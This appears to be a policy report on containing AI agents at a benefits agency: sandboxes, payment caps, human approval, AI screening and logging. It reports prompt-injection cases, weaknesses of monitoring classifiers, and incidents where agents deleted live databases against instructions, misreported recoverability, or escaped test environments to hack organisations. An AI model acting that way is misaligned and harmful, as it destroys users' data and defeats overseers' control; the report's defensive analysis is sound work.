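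**Network access.** The agent's traffic passes through a proxy, a program that blocks requests to any destination not on an approved list. This makes it harder for the agent to leak data or download malware, but an attacker can still misuse an approved destination. In one attack that an outsider disclosed to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file caused Claude Cowork to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork cannot work without those servers. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination means approving everything the agent could do there, and its proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credential.

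An agent needs both file and network restrictions, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. Without network restrictions, an agent under an attacker's control could send out sensitive files. Without file restrictions, it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

**Credentials.** An organisation can keep passwords and tokens (strings of characters that give software access to an account) outside the sandbox. For example, when Claude Code runs in the cloud, its requests to a code repository go through a proxy, which checks that the agent is changing only the part of the repository it was assigned and then attaches the token. An attacker who controls the agent can't steal the token, but can still make the agent do anything the proxy allows.

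**Computing resources.** Caps on processor time, memory and storage stop a runaway program from slowing other systems or running up a large bill. They offer little protection against most other harm. For example, deleting a database takes almost no computing power.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why these restrictions matter even with a well-trained model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's own defences did little because the instruction came from its user. File restrictions could have kept the credentials out of reach, and network restrictions could have blocked the outside address. All the attempts used the same prompt, so the result is not a general failure rate.

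### How strong the isolation should be

| Isolation | How it works | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process restrictions | The operating system limits what one program, and any program it starts, can access | Anything that runs outside the restricted program |
| Container | The agent has its own file system and network settings but shares the host computer's kernel | Flaws in the shared kernel, and any folders or keys that someone connects to the container |
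| Virtual machine | Software simulates a separate computer with its own kernel | Flaws in that software, and any folders or accounts that someone connects to the machine |
| Separate network | The agent's computer has no route to live systems | Everything else on the same network, and files that people carry across |

Process restrictions are the easiest to set up, but they can cover less than their users expect. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the commands the agent runs, but not the agent's file tools or its connectors to other services. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore warns that the built-in sandbox is not sufficient for fully unattended work, and recommends a container, a virtual machine or restrictions around the whole program. Of these, a virtual machine gives the strongest separation but takes the most effort.

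How strong the sandbox should be also depends on who supervises the agent. A developer may be able to judge whether a command is dangerous, but a benefits caseworker probably can't. In such cases, Anthropic recommends boundaries that don't rely on the user's expertise. It also found that standard components, such as virtual machine software, held up, while parts it had built itself failed, including the proxy that allowed the upload. An agency with less security expertise than Anthropic should be even more reluctant to build its own. Strong isolation also makes logging harder, because security software on the host computer can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine.

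The main measured benefit of sandboxing is convenience. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, but it gives no sample size or method, and the figure measures interruptions rather than harm. Fewer requests could still let people give more attention to each one, which matters because users approved about 93% of them. Alhindi's tests of fixed limits on a team of agents are more direct evidence of safety because they counted successful attacks.

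### What autonomy limits can and cannot bound

Each kind of autonomy limit addresses a different harm.

| Limit | Harm it bounds | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted tools | Actions that none of the tools can perform | Misuse of a permitted tool |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen or forgotten credential after it expires | Anything done before it expires |
| Spending and rate caps | Harm that builds up over many actions | One disastrous action, or a slow series that stays under the cap |
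| Time limits | Faults that continue unnoticed | Fast damage |
| Automatic stops | Further harm after a defined warning sign | Harm before the stop, and warning signs that nobody defined |
| Rollback | Lasting damage to data | Disclosures, and money that has already left |

A credential should be narrow as well as short-lived, because an agent with access to everything can do a lot of damage in a minute. Railway, which hosts software and databases, offers tokens that cover a customer's whole account, one workspace or a single project. Abdelwahab describes these options on the company's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He also recommends Railway's connector for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. His claim that an agent using the connector therefore cannot "go rogue" is too strong, because Agent C could divert every claimant's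 money with only two tools, one that changes bank details and one that releases payments.

Rolling back an agent's deletion depends on the live system keeping the data. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that when a program requests the deletion of a storage volume, the company will now wait 48 hours before permanently deleting it. Customers can undo the deletion during that time.

### Capping Agent C's payments

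Suppose Agent C's payments average $400 and it has to stop if it releases 50 payments in an hour. This limits the number of payments but not their size, so a single payment of $1 million would still go through. A fault that diverted 49 payments an hour would never trigger the stop and could divert 1,176 payments in a day, worth about $470,000.

The agency therefore also needs a cap on the size of each payment and on the total value per day. With a daily cap, the most that a fault could divert is:

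Maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

If the daily cap is $80,000 and staff compare payments with claimants' records every day, the agent can pay out at most $80,000 between checks. If they compare them once every five days, it can pay out up to $400,000. The agency can reduce this maximum by lowering the cap or checking more often, but a low cap will also stop legitimate payments. A sensible cap would be slightly above the agent's usual daily total, and an officer could raise it before a predictable peak, such as the week before a public holiday.

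The payment system should enforce the caps, because Agent C could misread or ignore a cap that exists only in its instructions. Even a well-designed cap would not protect the first claimant whose rent money goes to a stranger, so the agency would still need to confirm changes of bank details with claimants.

A cap works less well for Agent B, because a single leaked address could do the worst harm even if the agency limited the agent to 20 case files an hour. It would be safer to give the agent a credential that opens only the case it is summarising and to start a new session for each case. A planted instruction in one file could then expose only the people in that file. A network restriction would also stop Agent B from sending an address outside the agency, though not from putting it in a summary for the wrong member of staff.

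### Federal advice on containment

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which includes advice on preventing agents from acting outside their authority. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it notes that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said the preceding summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

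The advice on containment includes these measures:

- Give an agent only the access that its task requires.
- Where possible, run it on single-use infrastructure, which the organisation discards afterwards, and limit communication between agents to intended channels.
- State the scope of the task and any restrictions clearly in the agent's instructions.
- Find and restrict the ways an agent could keep itself running or communicate without authorization.
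- Restrict network access, if possible to a strict approved list, and route it through a monitored gateway.
- Decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, and automate the enforcement.
- Build a way to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity rapidly.
- Test the controls before relying on them.

The three bodies also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. This is a more demanding assumption than organisations usually make about their own software. An agent trying to finish a task may find a folder that someone forgot to lock, which an ordinary program would not look for.

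NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks the operator's rules or controls. They include unauthorized financial transactions but count actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. If Agent C paid a stranger on its own initiative, that could be a control incident, but the same payment in response to a hidden instruction would not be. This distinction helps investigators look for the cause, but the payment should trigger an automatic stop in both cases.

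### Requirements for each tier

The table below proposes minimum requirements, with each tier adding to the one before. The last column shows whether a measure comes from a source or is inferred from the arguments above. None of the sources assigns its measures to these three tiers, so every tier assignment is an inference.

| Tier | Requirement | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Access only to the files the task needs | NIST, NSA and CISA |
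| 1 | Restrictions around the whole agent, including its file tools and connectors, if it runs unattended | Anthropic |
| 1 | No credentials for live systems within reach, confirmed by an automated search | Inferred |
| 1 | Caps on running time and computing costs | Inferred |
| 1 | A way to terminate the agent rapidly | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| 2 | A container or stronger isolation | Inferred |
| 2 | Network access only to approved destinations, through a monitored gateway | NIST, NSA and CISA |
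| 2 | A separate, narrow credential for each session, which staff can revoke | Anthropic |
| 2 | A cap on the number of actions, with an automatic stop | Inferred |
| 3 | Single-use infrastructure where possible | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| 3 | No network route to live systems that the task does not need | Inferred |
| 3 | Main credentials kept outside the sandbox | Anthropic |
| 3 | Caps on the value of each action and the daily total, enforced by the live system | Inferred |
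| 3 | Tests of the sandbox and the automatic stop before launch | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| 3 | After an incident, stronger containment before the agent restarts | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| 3 | Restart only with the agreement of someone outside the agent's team | Inferred |
| Any | A 48-hour delay before live databases delete anything permanently | Railway |
| Any | Backups that no agent can delete | Inferred |

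Agent A can meet the Tier 1 requirements and still browse the public web, since it has no private data to leak. Agents B and C would both have to meet the Tier 3 requirements, but their risks differ, so the agency would put most of its effort into file and network restrictions for Agent B and into payment caps for Agent C. A cap on value would not apply to Agent B, and its manager could simply record that.

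The controls in the last two rows protect databases rather than restrict agents. An organisation should apply them at every tier, because they still work if someone has put an agent in the wrong one.

### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold live data.

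The deletion took nine seconds, and PocketOS also lost access to its backups. Some of its customers could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later recovered the data.

Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to the whole account, although narrower tokens were available. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an older API endpoint that deleted data immediately.

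Many managers would have put this agent in Tier 1 because it worked in a test environment. Even so, several of the proposed requirements could have prevented the loss. File restrictions would have hidden the token if it was outside the agent's working folder. An automated search for live credentials might have found the token even if a developer had forgotten about it and declared that there were none. The 48-hour delay would have made the deletion easy to undo. An approved list of network destinations might not have helped, since the agent may have needed Railway for its legitimate work. Time limits and rate caps would not have stopped the deletion, because it took only a single command.

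In a similar case in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports. Jason Lemkin, the technology entrepreneur testing the agent, had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. In response, Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, along with better rollback.

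This separation would have met the Tier 1 rule against live credentials and probably prevented the deletion. The agent's mistake about recovery is a reason for staff to practise restoring data themselves before they need to. Both agents also had written instructions that should have stopped them. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project settings, and Lemkin had ordered a freeze. Clear instructions are worth giving, as NIST, NSA and CISA advise, but an organisation shouldn't count them as a sandbox or an autonomy limit.

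### Test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

This incident is a harder test of the proposed requirements than the deleted databases, because OpenAI had already limited the models' internet access. Stronger isolation might have failed too, but monitoring and a rapid stop would have offered a second chance to limit the damage. The models used a lot of computing power to get out, so a cap on it might have ended the attempt sooner. However, testers who want to see everything a model can do have a reason to set that cap high.

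Most organisations don't ask their agents to hack anything, so they are less likely to have an incident like this. But one of the models involved was already on the market, so the necessary skill is available outside AI companies' laboratories.

Running in a test environment should therefore never be enough to put an agent in a low tier. The tier should depend on what the agent could reach and do if the sandbox failed. A copy of Agent C that works with invented claimants and a dummy payment system could reasonably be in Tier 1. If a developer gives that copy a live payment credential, even for a single check, it belongs in Tier 3. An agent whose task is to break into computers also belongs there, even if all its data is invented, because it could use the same skill to do harm outside the sandbox.

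NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI to test an agent's sandbox only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. The benefits agency should therefore run any such test of Agent C's sandbox on a copy that has no connection to the real payment system.

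## When does human approval catch an agent's mistakes?

Agent C could send someone's rent money to a stranger even inside a sandbox and under a cap, so the benefits agency relies on an officer to refuse bad requests. In recent experiments, people in a similar position caught between 14% and 76% of the planted bad requests. They did best when the request showed the action's consequences, and worst when one dangerous request appeared in a long run of routine ones.

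### Four forms of human review

Approving each action is one way for a person to oversee an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, also describes planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards.

| Form | Example for Agent C | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving each action | An officer confirms each change of bank details | There may be more requests than anyone can read |
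| Approving a plan | An officer agrees to a list of 40 accounts to update after two banks merge | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Reviewing a batch afterwards | An officer checks a sample of yesterday's payments | The money may have gone |
| Watching with the power to stop | An officer follows the agent's first live run | The agent may act faster than the officer can react |

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous.

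In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did less to help people stop the problematic actions that did occur. An agency should therefore enforce a plan after approving it. In the bank merger example, the payment system could be set to accept changes only to the 40 listed accounts.

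In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), watching the agent helped people avoid manipulative website designs, largely because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But supervising was mentally tiring, and some people missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, too fast to expect an observer to stop it. Watching makes most sense for short trial runs, at a speed the observer can follow.

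### What a reviewer needs

For approval to work, the reviewer has to understand the action, have the time to examine it and the authority to refuse it, and see few enough requests to pay attention to each. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists similar conditions: knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the ability to intervene in time.

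*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

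Sometimes even a complete description of the action is not enough for the approver to catch a mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor, the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

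In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 approval requests, half of them unsafe. The study compared four ways of presenting the requests, with 20 volunteers for each.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
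| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last version's advantage over the full log could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, whether they saw the last version or the full log.

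For Agent C, a good approval request might state that the change would send a claimant's next $640 to an account the agency has never paid, and that the instruction came from a new email address. The payment system should generate this description, because an agent under an attacker's control could write a misleading one. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 participants, only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

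A clearer presentation can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display of an agent's work and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier study in the same series, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

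We can learn little about authority from the experiments, because participants could refuse a request without annoying a manager. An officer with a backlog may feel less free to refuse. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and the officer's performance targets should not count requests cleared. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) places the duty to prevent rubber-stamping on the organisation, through training and its processes. This seems right, because an individual officer can do little about the size of the queue.

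### What people miss

Three other experiments planted bad requests or faulty work among sound ones.

Anthropic's study was by far the largest. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

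*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested human review of finished work. Each of 36 programmers completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect.

| Experiment | People | Planted faults | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence shown | 20 | 6 of 12 requests | 76% |
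| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 request per session | 14% |

People did worst where faults were rarest. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but the pattern is a good reason to expect less than 76% from an officer who sees one fraudulent request a week. Anthropic's testers also had little at stake, as they weren't working on their own code. However, some of Yan's unwanted actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group approved. They blocked 68% of the other unwanted actions.

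Anthropic's testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as they reviewed more requests. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

The programmers' failures are harder to blame on carelessness. In 65 of 71 tasks with a hidden defect, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But many of these checks, such as running the supplied example again, could not have exposed the defect. In five cases, the programmer produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it. Programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is of little use. Time was a better sign, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

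These problems are much older than AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues recount how Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983, arguing that automation turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in. Later research found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable and tend to defer to its recommendations, which is called automation bias. Research on security warnings found similar habits, with few phone users paying attention to the permissions an app requested. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's point to agents and argues that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

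### What an approval rate can tell you

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. Most of the requests were probably fine, so these figures don't prove that people click without reading, although they are often taken as proof of it.

An approval rate doesn't show how many bad requests a reviewer catches. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. A reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random would also approve 97%, but would stop only 3% of the bad ones.

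The agency can tell the two reviewers apart by planting invented bad payments in the queue, but it needs a fair number of them. If an officer stops all 30 planted requests, the agency can be about 95% confident that the officer misses fewer than one in ten requests of that kind. At one planted request per working day, this would take six weeks. The agency should also plant some unusual but legitimate requests, because otherwise an officer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

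A second officer could independently recheck a random sample of approved requests, which might uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Decision times are also useful. Hsu and colleagues would reject a bank's claim about an agent's level of autonomy if the approval logs showed "reflexive acceptance". A two-second approval of a bank change is worth questioning, though a quick decision isn't always careless.

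Telling officers how they did may help them catch more mistakes. The programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice could explain some of the improvement. The alertness that follows a mistake may not last. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence for testing regularly rather than once a year, because the second group had only six people.

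### How many requests can one person review?

A reviewer's capacity is simple to calculate:

Requests per day = reviewing time per day ÷ time per request

An officer who reviews requests for 6 hours a day, at 3 minutes each, can examine 120. If Agent C sends 1,200 a day, the officer has 18 seconds for each. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers spent about that long on each short description and approved 55% of unsafe requests. They spent twice as long on the better presentations, and none of them had to telephone a claimant.

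The agency could hire ten officers, but asking for fewer approvals would be cheaper. Suppose 1,080 of the 1,200 requests are payments into established accounts. Agent C's action rules require only a notice and a day's delay for those, so one officer would have to review only the other 120, which are changes of bank details and first payments. If confirming a change with the claimant takes 10 minutes instead of 3, the officer can handle only 36 of these requests, so the agency has to time the real task before deciding how many officers it needs.

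Even 120 requests a day may be too many for one person to review. Anthropic's testers had almost stopped catching dangerous commands after 50 requests, though they were reviewing in the middle of other work, so the same threshold may not apply to the agency. The agency could still split the queue between two officers and use planted requests to check whether they catch fewer as a shift goes on.

The agency also needs a rule for days when requests exceed capacity. The extra requests should wait, and the system should never approve one because a timer has run out. A cap on how many requests Agent C may submit would help keep them within capacity and make deliberate flooding harder. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. Delayed payments can hurt claimants too, so the agency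 should assign another officer when the queue grows.

People switch approvals off when they become too annoying. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also found that time and fatigue affect how closely they monitor an agent. At the benefits agency, individual officers should not be able to switch approvals off.

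### Should a second AI model screen requests?

Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code to address approval fatigue. In this mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those in its project without a check. Most actions that carry more risk go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about those.

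The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decisions. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which makes it harder for instructions hidden in them to influence it. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

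Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It wrongly allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because there were only 52 of these actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of them, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions.

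The best argument for automated screening is that human approval is often worse. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring an inattentive reviewer's approval as well as auto mode's would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

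But Anthropic sells the product, and the comparison is with people who were barely reading. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which most of the risky actions got through. Many of them were file edits that the classifier never checked.

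In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. This weakness is worrying for Agent C, because the main question about a change of bank details is whether the claimant really asked for it, and a model can't determine that from the message alone. If the screener and the agent use closely related models, they may also make the same mistakes.

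People also miss mistakes when they review only the actions that a model flags as suspicious. In another of Yan's groups, a model screened the assistant's 18 actions and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 unwanted ones. Users approved 46% of the unwanted actions. The requests described each action in the same neutral words that the other groups saw. A better design might state why the model flagged an action and require the officer to write a reason for approving it.

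Suppose 12 of Agent C's 1,200 daily requests are bad. At Anthropic's error rates, a screener would flag about 10 of the 12 and wrongly flag about 5 good ones, so an officer would have only 15 requests to examine. If the officer approved 46% of the 10 bad ones, nearly 5 would go through, plus the 2 that the screener missed. If the system refused everything the screener flagged, only those 2 would go through, but about 5 claimants would be wrongly refused. The agency's error rates could be quite different, because Anthropic measured its rates on coding rather than payments.

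A screener can therefore decide alone when a mistake would be easy to reverse. Otherwise, it should be able to refuse a request or pass it to a person, but not approve it. Before using a screener, the agency should test it with planted requests drawn from the agency's own work. The agent should not be able to change the screener's settings. Screening does not replace a sandbox. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments because the classifier may still allow some risky actions.

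### Approval requirements for each tier

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that low-risk navigation may need only logging and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. The requirements below follow the same principle, but their details are inferences from the experiments and the capacity calculation.

| Tier | Human approval | AI screening | Testing the reviewers |
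| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None inside the sandbox, but staff review a sample of the work afterwards | May approve or refuse actions outside the sandbox | Plant a few errors in the samples |
| 2 | A person approves the plan and any action that is hard to undo | May approve easily reversible actions, and passes the rest to a person | Plant requests every month |
| 3 | A named person outside the agent's team approves each high-harm action, and two people approve the worst | May refuse a high-harm action or add a warning, but never approve one | Plant requests every week, and reduce the workload if detection falls |
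| Not permitted | Nobody can approve the action | Blocks any attempt | Confirm that the block works |

Requiring two officers to approve a request can catch more mistakes, but the benefit depends on how independently they judge it. If each officer misses 40% of bad requests and their errors are independent, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). But if the second officer sees the first one's approval and trusts it, the pair may still miss close to 40%. None of the experiments tested pairs of reviewers, so where a real pair would fall in that range is unknown.

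The agency can make the officers' errors more independent by giving them different jobs. One could check the case file while the other calls the claimant, and neither should see the other's decision before making their own. A second approver also makes it harder for one corrupt officer to let a fraudulent payment through.

Every request would need two reviews, so two officers could still handle only 120 requests a day between them. The agency should therefore reserve two-person approval for a few actions, such as very large payments, changes to many accounts at once, and any increase in Agent C's caps.

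Approval is less suitable for Agent B. Its worst mistake would be to include one protected address in an otherwise good summary, and the programmers' experience suggests that people easily miss a flaw in work that looks finished. Software that compares each summary with a list of protected addresses would catch exact matches more dependably. An officer should still approve any summary that leaves the case team, because a sentence such as "she now lives above her sister's bakery" would not match anything on the list.

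## How much should be logged at each tier?

If a claimant's rent money goes to a stranger, the benefits agency has to find out why. Agent C, which changes bank details and releases payments, may have misread a message or followed a planted instruction, or an officer may have approved a fraudster's request. Each fault needs a different fix, but the payment looks the same in all three cases, so the agency has to rely on its logs to tell them apart.

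### What an agent's log must contain

According to the Government of Canada's *Event Logging Guidance*, logs must contain enough information to establish what happened and who or what caused it. For ordinary software, a few fields provide much of this information. In OMB memo M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, Young (2021) told US agencies to record fields such as the time, session, user and command.

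An agent's log needs more than this, because the text an agent reads can change what it does.

| What to record | What it reveals about a misdirected payment |
| --- | --- |
| The instruction, including the agent's standing instructions | Whether anyone asked for the change, and in what words |
| The data the agent read | Whether a planted instruction reached it |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | Which account number the agent entered, and whether the payment system accepted it |
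| The identity and permissions it used | Whether it acted through its own account, and whether that account should have allowed the change |
| Approvals | Who agreed, when, and what the request showed them |
| The model and configuration version | Whether the fault began with a new model or a changed setting |

Each entry also needs an accurate time and an identifier that links it to the rest of the job, including work by sub-agents.

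If the agency recorded Agent C's tool calls but not the data it read, the log would show that the agent entered a new account number, but not whether the number came from the claimant's email or from hidden text in an attachment. Running the agent again might not reveal the source, because a model can respond differently to the same input and the provider may have replaced the model since.

Software outside the model should write these entries. The agent's explanation is worth keeping as a clue, but it can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database and then wrongly told its user that he couldn't restore it.

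### Recording, keeping, reviewing and alerting

Logging involves four decisions: what to record, how long to keep it, how often a person reviews it, and which events send someone an immediate alert. What the agency records should vary least between tiers, because it can change the other three decisions at any time but can't go back and record something it missed.

Storage space is rarely a good reason to log less for an agent that works with text. If each of Agent C's 1,200 daily requests produced 200 kilobytes of text, about the length of a short novel, a year of logs would take up roughly 88 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Agents that work from screenshots would need far more space.

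Reviewing logs takes more resources than recording them, and earlier reviews can prevent more harm. Agent C could divert $2.4 million before a monthly review, even under its daily cap. If an alert led someone to stop it within an hour, the loss would be at most 50 payments, or about $20,000.

Reviewing a sample finds common faults much more easily than rare ones. If a fraction *p* of an agent's actions are faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* actions includes at least one fault is:

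Chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When 2% of actions are faulty, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty action. When one in a thousand is faulty, the chance drops to 5%. In either case, the reviewer still has to recognise the fault. Sampling is good enough for Agent A's drafts, but for a rare but disastrous action the agency needs an alert that checks every log entry.

### The federal attempt at logging tiers

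M-21-31 followed the SolarWinds attack and created four tiers of event logging. The memo ranked types of log by how useful they are for detecting threats, and agencies had two years to progress from the most useful types to all of them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* reports where 23 civilian agencies stood in August 2023, when the two years ended:

| Tier | Requirement | Deadline | Agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
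| 0, not effective | Most useful logs missing or incomplete | None | 17 |
| 1, basic | Most useful logs only | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Logs of intermediate usefulness as well | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | All required logs | August 2023 | 3 |

Twenty of the 23 agencies had missed the memo's final deadline. Seventeen agencies cited a lack of funding or other resources, and 17 cited a need for more storage. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year. It estimated that it would have to collect 70 terabytes a day, and the memo required agencies to keep almost every type of log for 12 months in active storage and 18 more in cheaper "cold" storage. Its archive would therefore have grown from about 2,600 terabytes to about 64,000, before compression. Another agency expected to need more than nine years to comply without extra money for contractors.

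The scoring made the results look somewhat worse than they were. An agency stayed at tier 0 until all its systems met the tier 1 requirements, so one agency was rated tier 0 with 98% of the work done. But even more lenient scoring would not have put many agencies at tier 3. In May 2026, all 19 of the logging recommendations in GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) were still open, including one for the Social Security Administration.

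M-21-31's results are better evidence against giving every system nearly the same strict rule than against tiered logging. Its tiers were stages that every agency had to pass through to reach the top one. Young told agencies to start with their high-impact systems, but low-impact systems eventually needed the same logs for the same 30 months. The results also don't show how much security the missing logs would have provided, because GAO measured compliance rather than undetected attacks.

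### The 2026 replacement

On 22 May 2026, OMB withdrew its earlier logging memo, M-21-31. In the new memo, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) acknowledged that M-21-31 had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but wrote that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. The new memo gives priority to spotting suspicious activity as it happens and reconstructing it afterwards.

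| | M-21-31 | M-26-14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to collect | A long list of log types | Logs that support 11 activities, plus any the agency's own plan adds |
| Ready to search | 12 months | 6 months |
| Total retention | 30 months | 12 months |
| Maturity levels | 0 to 3 | 0 to 4 |
| Reported score | One level for the whole agency | Percentage of systems at each level |

Reporting by system is a clear improvement because an agency with 98% of its systems in order can now show that. Each system still gets the level of its weakest element, such as its inventory or its data retention.

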